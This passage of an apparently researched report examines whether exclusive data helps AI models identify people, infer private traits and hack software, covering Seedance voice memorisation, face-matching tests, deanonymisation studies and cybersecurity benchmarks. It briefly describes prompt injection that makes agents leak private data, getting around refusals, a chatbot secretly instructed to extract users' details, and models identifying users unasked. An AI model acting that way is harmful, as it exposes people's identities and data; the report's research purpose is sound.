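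Pan said he had given the model no prompt, text or voice recording (CGTN, 2026). RealTime Mandarin's *Seedance 2.0 release causes anxiety in China's film industry and beyond* mentions "a simple prompt" but also reports that he supplied neither his name nor any audio. In another clip, generated from a photo of the front of Mediastorm's office, the camera moved round to the back and showed a car park that Pan said matched the real one. He concluded that ByteDance had trained the model extensively on his company's videos, according to ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026).

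The operators of ByteDance's Jimeng app responded the same day by announcing that users could no longer give the model realistic photos or videos of people as reference subjects. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) adds that anyone who wanted a digital avatar now had to record their own face and voice live. The headline implies that face-to-voice conversion was a separate feature, but the announcement describes a wider block on pictures of real people. ByteDance staff cited user feedback and the need to respect limits on creativity. They did not explain where the voice had come from, and their quoted statements neither confirm nor deny Pan's conclusion.

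One possible explanation is that the model memorised Pan. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical report, describes a model that generates picture and sound together. A model trained on videos with sound could link a face that appears in hundreds of them to that person's voice. The model could also have learned what the back of the office looks like if Mediastorm had filmed there.

Alternatively, the model may have inferred a plausible voice from general links between faces and voices. A face gives clues to a person's sex, age and weight, all of which affect how they sound. In *Vclip*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such clues predict a voice. They built a system that scores how well a face and a voice match, and it ranked a true pair above a false one about 90% of the time. They then used it to choose artificial voices for 500 faces and measured how close each voice was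 to the person's real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

| How the system chose the voice | Similarity to the real voice |
|---|---|
| Without looking at the face | 0.13 |
| From the face | 0.25 |
| By cloning a recording | 0.59 |

With the face as input, the model closed only about a quarter of the gap between a random voice and a cloned one. Shi and colleagues argue that a face contains too little information to reconstruct a voice, and that several voices may suit it equally well. *Face2VoiceSync* (2025) also treats a face as compatible with a range of voices. A larger model might pick up more clues, but it could not recover information that the photo lacks.

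A third possibility is that the model received more than the photo. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to three audio clips and three videos as references, and ByteDance designed it to reproduce a voice from them. Reports of the prompt conflict, so there is some doubt about what Pan entered. The app could also have used information from his user account, though nobody has reported evidence of that.

Memorisation is the most likely explanation. General links could produce a male voice of about the right age, but not a particular car park. Other users' clips also suggest that the model had learned from footage of famous people. *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Hollywood groups complained about the tool's use of actors' likenesses. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that clips of the Hong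 Kong actor Stephen Chow led his agent to ask whether they were legal. But the evidence that the model reproduced one man's voice and office is his own judgement. Nobody has published a measured comparison, and people readily hear a familiar voice when the face on screen is their own.

A better test would give the model photos of people who have many public videos, a few, or none, and have strangers or a speaker-recognition program compare the generated voices with the real ones. If the voices matched closely only for people with many videos, memorisation would be the cause. Including people who posted only private clips on ByteDance's own services would show whether exclusive data was involved.

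Even if Pan is right, his case is weak evidence that exclusive data is dangerous. Mediastorm publishes its videos on Bilibili, which ByteDance does not own, so other developers could collect them too. Anyone could also imitate Pan by cloning his voice from one of those videos. The ability would be more dangerous to private people whose voices an attacker could not otherwise get, but they are much less likely to appear in the training data often enough for a model to memorise them.

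### Doorbells and glasses

Home cameras and smart glasses take new pictures of people who did not post anything. In December 2025, Amazon added Familiar Faces, which is off by default, to its Ring cameras in the United States. An owner who turns it on can name up to 50 people, and the camera's alerts then include the person's name when one of them is at the door. The search covers only one household's list, so a burglar or a passing stranger remains anonymous. To follow one person down a street, Amazon would need to search across households or against photos from elsewhere. Because the footage already exists, that is more a decision about software and policy than a technical problem.

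Meta's glasses could draw on a larger database. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a feature, known internally as Name Tag, that would tell wearers who they were looking at. The options under discussion included recognising only people the wearer was already connected to on a Meta service, and also recognising strangers with public accounts, for example on Instagram. The first option would mostly identify people the wearer could already name. Recognising strangers would let any wearer learn someone's name in the street, as PimEyes users can by uploading a snapshot, but without taking out a phone.

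Both products could use a face-comparing network that any competitor could build. Meta's advantage would be its lists of named people, which the glasses would search at run time.

### Models that cannot identify people and models that refuse

A chatbot that doesn't name the person in a photo may be unable to identify them, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. The difference matters because users can sometimes get around a refusal, and anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

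Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel provide evidence that many open vision-language models can't reliably match faces. They showed 27 of these models pairs of faces and asked whether both pictures were of the same person. Across six tests, the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% accuracy, while a far smaller specialist network averaged 97.3%. Nine of the models scored within one point of 50%, which is what guessing would give.

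Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL3 models scored 61.7% at one billion parameters and 72.1% at eight billion, but only 72.6% at 38 billion. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model scored 70.3%, below the 76.6% of the 7-billion one. Extra training on face data raised one InternVL3-based model's score by about two points. Suitable training therefore matters much more than size for this skill, but the specialist model learned it from a research collection, not from exclusive data.

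The models were also less accurate for some groups than for others. On a separate test, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly judged 76.7% of the pairs of white faces and 60.4% of the pairs of African faces. If the errors were false matches, someone who relied on the model to identify a suspect would be more likely to wrongly accuse an African person than a white person.

These tests cover only open models and only comparisons between two pictures. A model could fail at comparing strangers and still name a film star whose captioned photos appeared many times in its training data. Commercial models are harder to judge. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had much room for improvement on a wider set of face tasks in Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), *FaceXBench*, but both models now have successors. As in the geolocation tests, a commercial model's low score can also be partly due to refusals.

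Developers' system cards have mostly reported refusals. In its 2023 card for GPT-4V, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse requests to identify people in photos, and that the model did so more than 98% of the time. In its 2024 card for GPT-4o, it reported that the released model refused 98% of the requests to identify a speaker by voice that it should have refused, up from 83% for an earlier version. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, Claude refuses to name people in images. None of these statements shows how many people the model could name without its refusal training. To find out, a developer would have to test a version that had not yet learned to refuse.

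Blocking a use in an app also leaves the model's ability in place. ByteDance stopped people from uploading pictures of strangers to Jimeng, but this did not remove any voices from Seedance's weights. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the company later added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut for paying users in many countries, including the United States.

A rule about faces can also miss other ways to identify someone. A model that will not match a face may still read a name badge, notice a distinctive tattoo or recognise a small company's logo on a T-shirt, then search the web for the person. The person loses their anonymity either way, but a test that counts only face matches would record the model as safe.

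## What can a model do with email, messages and posts?

People reveal who they are and where they live in what they write, often without meaning to. A model can expose these details in several ways, and exclusive data plays a different part in each. A model trained on private messages may memorise some of them and repeat them later. A model that was not trained on a person's messages may still infer their age or home town from a few that a user pastes in. A model connected to a mailbox can look these details up.

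Researchers have studied these mechanisms unevenly. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic ways to stop chats from leaking. Fewer than 8% dealt with inference, leaks through AI agents or the compiling of scattered facts about a person, although Mireshghallah and Li think these cause the most pressing harms.

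### Memorising private text

Memorisation depends on exclusive data more directly than the other mechanisms do, because a model can't repeat a private message unless someone trained it on that message. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) devised a way to measure the risk. The developer plants made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data, trains the model as usual, and then checks whether the model gives the canaries a higher probability than similar text that was not in the data.

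In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a language model on it. They then ranked all the nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them, and calculated what they call exposure:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets, and the rank is the planted secret's place in the list, with 1 as the most likely. There are a billion possible numbers, so the maximum exposure is about 30. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the next number. If it had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 20.

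A user may not come across a secret even when its exposure is high. After the words "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, although the secret began with 2. An attacker who could see the model's probabilities could still search for the whole number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also measures exposure, and separately tests whether the model writes out the code.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Gmail's feature for suggesting how to finish a sentence. Google had trained it on the emails of millions of users, and it offered its suggestions to other users. The researchers planted phrases of five or seven random words between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences of words. The model showed no measurable memorization of the phrases planted least often. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which means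 it ranked in the top thousandth of the alternatives. This is little help to an attacker, because if three words of the phrase are unknown and the vocabulary has 20,000 words, about 8 billion of the 8 trillion possible phrases would still rank above the right one.

Google trained the commercial model behind Smart Compose on private email. Google's statement that it does not use Gmail content for training covers only Gemini.

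More recent experiments explain why Smart Compose memorised so little. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted invented biographies, chats and other texts into the data up to 256 times each. The models trained on more data memorised less, because the same number of copies made up a smaller share of it. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than usual.

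With 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail almost every time if the attacker already knew most of the others. It did much worse when the attacker had only a name. If memorisation depended only on the biography's share of the training data, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, would need about 2,400 copies to memorise it equally well. The true number is probably lower for a leading model, which has far more parameters, and lower still if the developer adds the private data late in training. A phone number in an email signature could easily appear that often, unlike an address mentioned in a single message.

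Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies, and these models could still supply the personal details. Removing duplicate emails from a training set would therefore not remove a fact that someone had worded differently in many messages.

The chats are a closer match to private messages. Each belonged to an invented user with a random username and a set of personal traits. Given a description of the traits, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username out of ten 34% of the time at best, after training on 64 copies of each chat. Guessing would get 10%. Given a username instead, the model did little better than chance at picking the traits. A model can learn to connect a description with an account, but only weakly and after much repetition.

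Model size also affects how much personal information a model reproduces from the same training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models. Given the text just before each item, the model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the model with 160 million reproduced 2.7%. An attacker would rarely have the preceding text of a private email, so these figures probably overstate the danger from a mail archive. Even so, a large model trained on an exclusive archive could leak details that no rival's model contains.

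### Inferring traits from how people write

A model can infer personal details about a writer from text that wasn't in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make hook turns.

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess eight traits of each user from that user's comments: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex, at 97.8%, and least accurate for income, at 62.5%. For location, they were right 86% of the time. The researchers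 estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did.

The researchers had written the answer key themselves by reading the comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine. A guess therefore counted as right if it matched their judgment, which could be wrong. The test also left out traits that the researchers could not guess with reasonable confidence, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model can guess the traits of users who reveal less.

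General progress explains this ability better than exclusive data does. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 51% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion, and the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the comments beyond a few common links and quotations. Removing all the place names a commercial tool could detect helped only partly, as GPT-4 still located about 55% of the users from slang and other context.

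A company that runs a chatbot can also get more text by having the chatbot ask users questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out each user's home location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal this information. The chatbot got 59.2% of these facts right. Its operator would not need an existing archive because it would build one from the conversations.

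### Finding the person behind an account

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify people from details in their posts, such as a job or a city. The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

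Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed past research, it appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the counts are uncertain.

An agent that searches the web one person at a time is hard to study, so the team also built a system that compares whole collections of profiles. A model first summarises what each user has revealed. The system turns each summary into an embedding, as face-recognition programs do with photos, and finds the profiles with the closest embeddings. A stronger model then compares the details, picks the best match or none, and rates its confidence. The attacker can ignore any match rated below a chosen threshold.

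The table shows how well this worked for 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Precision is the share of the system's matches that are right, and recall is the share of people it correctly matches. The older method compares lists of traits such as job titles and cities.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision (%) | Recall at 99% precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1 | 0.1 |
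| Embeddings only | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| Embeddings and a reasoning model | 54.2 | 45.1 |

These users had linked their accounts publicly, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Every LinkedIn profile also had a matching account in the collection, which an attacker could not count on. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision:

precision = π·T / [π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F]

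Here π is the share of people who have a matching account. Among those people, T is the share the system matches correctly and M is the share it matches wrongly. F is the share of people without a matching account for whom it names one anyway. Suppose T is 50% and both M and F are 2%. If everyone has an account, precision, the share of the system's matches that are right, is 96%. If only one person in a hundred has one, precision falls to 20%. An attacker can keep precision high by accepting only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit accounts, the system could still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision when only one user in 10,000 had one.

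The system matched many more people when it had more text about each one. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two accounts, one for a general forum and one for specialist forums, and had the system match the accounts. With the same models and at 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who mention many films may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a platform with a fuller record of its users could identify far more of them with the same model.

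It is harder to tell how much the models relied on their training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most developers have trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn. Giving the model more time to reason improved the results, so memory alone can't explain them. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, might get better results from a model trained on LinkedIn profiles, but the study did not include one.

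Other studies suggest that the ability is widespread. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisits a case in which researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named people. Given very few ratings per person, AI agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for the original method. In a separate set of 20 cases, Claude 4.5 linked 16 records to the right person without being asked to identify anyone. Telling the agents to protect privacy suppressed this behaviour but made them worse at their assigned work.

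By late 2026, a model could sometimes name an author from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55.5% of a set of peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and a small DeepSeek model for 5.4%. The models also did well on private texts whose authorship had never been public, so they probably had not memorised the answers. They may still have learned each researcher's topics and writing style from published papers.

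These scores don't fit well with the idea that a large archive of personal text gives its owner the lead. Anthropic has no social network or email service, yet its models beat Google's. The comparison is rough because Fable, though not Opus, ran at a higher reasoning setting than Argon. It also concerns people who publish under their own names. Exclusive data would matter more for someone who writes only private emails, because no other developer could learn how they write, but nobody has published a test of this.

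### Linking accounts and locating their owners

In September 2026, Anthropic tested models on text-based tasks like those of an intelligence analyst. In one test, a model had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person. Anthropic used AI to write the messages for 200 of these tasks, set among fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The people were invented, so no developer could have had data about them.

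Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, the open-weight model from Moonshot, was about as good on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was thinner and the characters took more care to hide. A typical task contained 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic warns that the messages were repetitive and unnatural, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how they would do on real accounts.

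The other test used real tweets from 2010. Anthropic gave each model a week of posts by each of 1,697 users and asked where each user lived. It defined a user's home as the centre of the area from which they tweeted most. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked any search that contained a user's pseudonym or quoted their posts. A separate check found no sign that the models had memorised the tweets.

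| Model | Median error (km) | Users for whom it searched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 | over 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 | over 99 |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 | over 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 | 57 |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.0 | 87 |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 | over 99 |

Always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km. The models were therefore good at finding the right metropolitan area, but they seldom found the user's home. At least one of the six models reliably guessed within 1 km of the home for 135 users, or 8%. Of those users, 95 had mentioned a specific location, such as a street, a postcode or a university hall. Another 17 revealed where they lived through dialect, local events, sports teams and similar clues. Anthropic attributes the other 23 mostly to luck, because the model guessed the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

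The models' scores are close. Kimi K3's median error was ten times Mythos Preview's in Anthropic's photo test, but only 1.3 times in the tweet test. Anthropic concludes that the core skills are now common to many models. The content of the tweets may also limit how much a better model can gain. If someone names their university hall, almost any model can look it up, and if a week of posts contains nothing more precise than a local radio station, even the best model can only find the city. Web search also helps models with less knowledge. Anthropic suspects that its own restrictions held the scores down, and that the best models might lead by more with free use of the web and several rounds of research.

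Moonshot has no known archive of tweets, yet its model came within a few kilometres of the best result, so a developer does not need one to locate people from their posts. But the test included no models from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which owns X. We therefore can't tell from it whether a model from the network's owner would do better. A fairer test would compare SpaceXAI's Grok with its rivals on recent posts from X and on posts from a network that SpaceXAI does not own. If training on X helps, Grok should do better relative to its rivals on the X posts.

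Some models tried to identify users to locate them, although Anthropic had not asked the models to do so. One user had written a memorial post that included their grandmother's surname. Two of the models searched genealogy records for the surname and found the family's metropolitan area, but their location estimates were about 90 km from the user's home.

### Connecting a model to a mailbox or a platform

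All these tests gave the model the text it needed or let it search the public web. An assistant connected to private data can find the relevant text by itself. It typically sends a query to the mail service, which returns the matching messages, and the software adds them to the model's input. The model needs no special skill or training for this.

Google's Connected Apps feature lets users link Gemini to Google Workspace or Google Photos, so it can look things up in their emails, files, calendar and pictures. Eligible users can also turn on Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on these sources to personalise its answers. Gemini Spark, an agent in beta testing, can use the same sources while it browses websites and runs code on a remote computer. Google warns that the files Spark saves there may contain sensitive information from the user's apps.

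Google states that disconnecting an app from Gemini leaves earlier chats in place, including anything Gemini quoted from the user's email. If the Memory feature is on, Gemini can refer back to those chats. An evaluator who disconnects a mailbox to see what the model can do without it would therefore also have to clear the chat history. Deleting an email from Gmail may also take days to affect Gemini's answers.

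A platform's owner could connect a model to everyone's data instead of one person's. SpaceXAI is well placed to do so because it runs both the Grok model and X. According to Mireshghallah and Li, by 2025 X's terms for AI training covered public posts, interactions, voice recordings and data from other services that people logged in to with their X account. These terms are for training, but the same records would be just as useful to a model that could search them at run time.

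Suppose someone has an anonymous account and a named account on the same social network, both registered with the same phone number. If an evaluator asks the model who runs the anonymous account, the model can't answer, and the evaluator may record it as safe. If the network's owner then lets the model search the registration records, it can answer immediately. The model hasn't changed, so testing it without the records could not have revealed this ability. A rival's stronger model would still fail without access to them.

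The owner could find that match with an ordinary database query. A language model is more useful when the evidence is spread across messages, for example when one account mentions a sick dog and another thanks a vet the next day. Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that models are already good at combining such details, and a platform holds many more details than any outsider can collect.

### Do consent and access rules solve the problem?

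Gemini searches only the accounts that a user has connected, and the user can disconnect them. A stalker with an ordinary Gemini subscription therefore gains no access to a victim's mailbox. This is a strong safeguard when people use the product as Google intends, and it makes the danger much smaller than the size of Google's archive suggests.

A mailbox contains other people's secrets, and the senders have no more say over whether Gemini reads their messages than over whether a model is trained on them. This is usually harmless, since the user could read the email anyway. It matters more when the user is an abusive former partner who wants to work out from years of saved messages where the other person might have moved.

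Access rules also fail when an intruder gets into the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used Claude to run much of its hacking. The group connected its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts, turned off read receipts so the victims would not notice, and exported their conversations in bulk. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The hacking cases in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found none that involved Fable or Mythos.

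An assistant can also leak data while following the rules. Mireshghallah and Li describe attacks in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and an AI agent that reads it sends private information to the attacker. An agent with access to more sources can leak more data. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as unexpectedly sharing a user's data with third parties.

Users' consent protects them least against the company that holds their data. That company decides what its staff and models may search, and it can change its terms, as Anthropic did when it began to train on consumer chats by default. Courts can also override users' choices. Mireshghallah and Li report that in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones. A government that can compel a company to search its archive could have a model read every message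 in it, which would once have taken thousands of analysts.

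## Do private code and security records make a model better at hacking?

Some developers also hold private records about software, such as source code, lists of known flaws and logs of attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the program or input that takes advantage of it. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits.

### What each kind of record could teach

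Internal code comes with its review history. If a reviewer rejects a change because the program would trust a number that a stranger could set, the history contains the unsafe version, the objection and the corrected version. A model trained on many such cases could learn to notice the same mistake in other programs. Open-source projects publish their reviews too, so a company's own history would add most where its software is unlike any public software.

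Private repositories, where programmers keep a project's code and its earlier versions, would mostly give a model more of the kinds of code it has already seen. The bigger risk is that the model memorises a detail about one system, such as a password left in a file. Unpublished vulnerability reports carry a similar risk. Until someone fixes the reported flaw, a model that has memorised the report could help an attacker even if the model has no skill at finding flaws.

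Training on records of past attacks gives a model facts, such as which groups target power companies and what tools they use. Training on transcripts of coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps, is more likely to improve its skill. These transcripts include the failed attempts and error messages that programmers rarely publish with their finished code.

### What Sec-Gemini gained from Google's records

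Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, report test scores for a system that combines Gemini with Google Threat Intelligence, data from Google's security firm Mandiant, and OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software. Sec-Gemini beat other models by at least 11% on CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test about security threats, and by at least 10.5% on CTI-Root Cause Mapping, a test of identifying the type of programming mistake behind a described vulnerability. When asked about Salt Typhoon, Sec-Gemini identified it as a hacking group, which some other models did not.

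Most of the benefit from these records probably came from access to them at run time. Burzstein and Tishchenko describe the security knowledge as close to real time, which suggests a live connection. Results for SecLM, the platform behind Google's commercial security tools, support this reading. DrScott (2025), a Google employee, reports in the post *Fueling AI Innovation in SecOps Products* that SecLM scored 88.5% on CTI-MCQ, 2 points above Sec-Gemini's original result and nearly 14 above the next best general model. On root cause mapping it scored 84.6%, 1.5 points below Sec-Gemini and 9 above the next best model. DrScott credits better retrieval of documents at run time and does not mention training on the records.

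Neither post gives a score for the same Gemini model without the records, so some of the lead may come from Gemini itself. It is also unclear whether the rival models could search for anything. If they could not, part of Google's margin comes from its model being able to look things up, and a rival connected to OSV, which is public, might have closed some of the gap.

These tests also have little to do with hacking, since knowing which group carried out last year's attack helps a defender more than an attacker. *CyberThreat-Eval*, a Microsoft benchmark drawn from the daily work of threat analysts, also suggests that such knowledge should come from outside the model. The models it tested often lacked detailed expertise and struggled to tell correct information from incorrect, so its workflow adds outside databases and feedback from human experts.

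### Where Claude Mythos's abilities came from

Anthropic gives a very different account of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill led the company to restrict access in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill, and attribute it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

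Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But it could still have learned how to find such flaws from private examples, just as a person who had studied a thousand confidential reports could go on to find a new one unaided.

Opus 5, from July 2026, is better evidence. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training this model on security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model had to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then exploit it. In the Firefox test, it started from known crashes, and the browser lacked some of its defences. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for both tests.

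| Model | OSS-Fuzz targets where it found a flaw (%) | OSS-Fuzz targets fully exploited | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5 | 0 | 22 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4 | 4 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0 | 13 | 221 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7 | 17 | 245 |

Opus 5 found flaws in twice as large a share of the targets as Opus 4.8 and produced six times as many Firefox exploits, although Anthropic had kept security tasks out of both models' training. General progress can evidently produce a great deal of hacking skill. The other three models each found flaws in about 80% of the targets, which may be close to the maximum possible, so the test is a poor guide to which of the three is best at finding flaws.

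Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 in writing exploits is harder to explain. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it trained Mythos 5 on security tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the gap partly to the training that Opus 5 missed, and also describes Mythos as a big model. Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's parameter count, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes, so outsiders can't separate the effect of training from that of size. The gap also depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole networks and found it about as good as Mythos 5. The early version of Opus 5 completed one of these simulations in eight of ten attempts.

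Coding and hacking skill do not have to improve at the same rate. According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's security abilities during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged the model better than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at security.

None of this evidence directly tests the effect of exclusive data. Leaving out security tasks is different from leaving out private code, and Anthropic lists "public and private datasets" among Opus 5's training sources. A developer can also train a model on security without exclusive data. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to identify vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. Developers could use the thousands of published flaws in open-source software for this kind of training.

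### What independent tests add

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. One index from June 2026 is too short a record to show whether the lead will last.

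The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to companies that used the model to check their software, so part of the rise may have come from companies searching more. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

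Owning security records is not enough to make a model good at hacking, just as owning Mapillary's street photos was not enough for Meta. Besides Mandiant and OSV, Google runs OSS-Fuzz, which continuously tests widely used open-source software for crashes. Yet Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench, a private test by the security company Irregular, while Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, according to scores gathered by Epoch AI. These scores don't settle whether training on security records helps, because Google has not said whether it trained Gemini 3 Pro on its records, and the model was about five months older than Mythos Preview, a long time in this field.

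### What the terms say about private code

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores private code for companies and individuals. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's terms have allowed it to train AI models on how people use Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data can include prompts, suggestions the user accepted or changed, the code around the cursor, and the names and layout of files. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) applies this to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not to the Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside AI developers for their own training.

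GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning stored code. But when someone uses Copilot on a private project, pieces of the code go to the model, and GitHub may train on them. Over months of work, these pieces could add up to much of the code. Employers can prevent this with their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars people from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

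As a result, organisations with business contracts have the best-protected code. A hospital with an enterprise plan is protected by default, but a freelancer who writes software for the same hospital on a personal plan has to know about the setting.

GitHub also offers rare direct evidence that such data improves a model. After it began training on interactions from Microsoft's own employees, programmers accepted more of the model's suggestions in several languages. GitHub gives no figures and does not compare the result with training on an equal amount of public code. People also accept suggestions because they are convenient, so the result is weak evidence about security.

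### Transcripts as a new exclusive source

Agent transcripts are accumulating quickly, and each developer gets them only from its own customers. OpenAI trains on interactions with Codex, and SpaceXAI trains on records from Cursor. Anthropic's opt-out policy for chats also covers coding sessions, according to *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*, from the news digest FeedBagel.

Some products also generate vulnerability records. OpenAI reports that Codex Security, which looks for flaws in customers' code, has scanned more than 30 million changes across over 30,000 codebases. People have marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks have counted over 500,000 more as fixed. Each record could pair a flaw with its repair, which would be excellent training material, but OpenAI's figures don't show that it trains on them. Anthropic had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities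 with Mythos Preview by April 2026, and the owners of the affected software had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic's records are exclusive only temporarily, because it plans to publish details no later than 135 days after reporting a flaw.

A competitor without customers can make a fair substitute for private code and security records. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm such errors by running the program. All 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 reported were real. A developer could therefore have agents look for bugs in open-source software and train on the successful attempts, which takes computing power but no private archive. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Street photographs have no substitute of this kind, because a model cannot check its guess about a back street without a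 picture of it.

General progress therefore fits the current evidence better than exclusive security records do. The main doubt is whether exclusive data contributed to that general progress. If transcripts from paying customers made Claude a better programmer, and that made it a better hacker, then exclusive data would have contributed to its hacking skill even if the transcripts contained nothing about security. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company has not published results for a model trained without the transcripts.

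### A fairer comparison between developers

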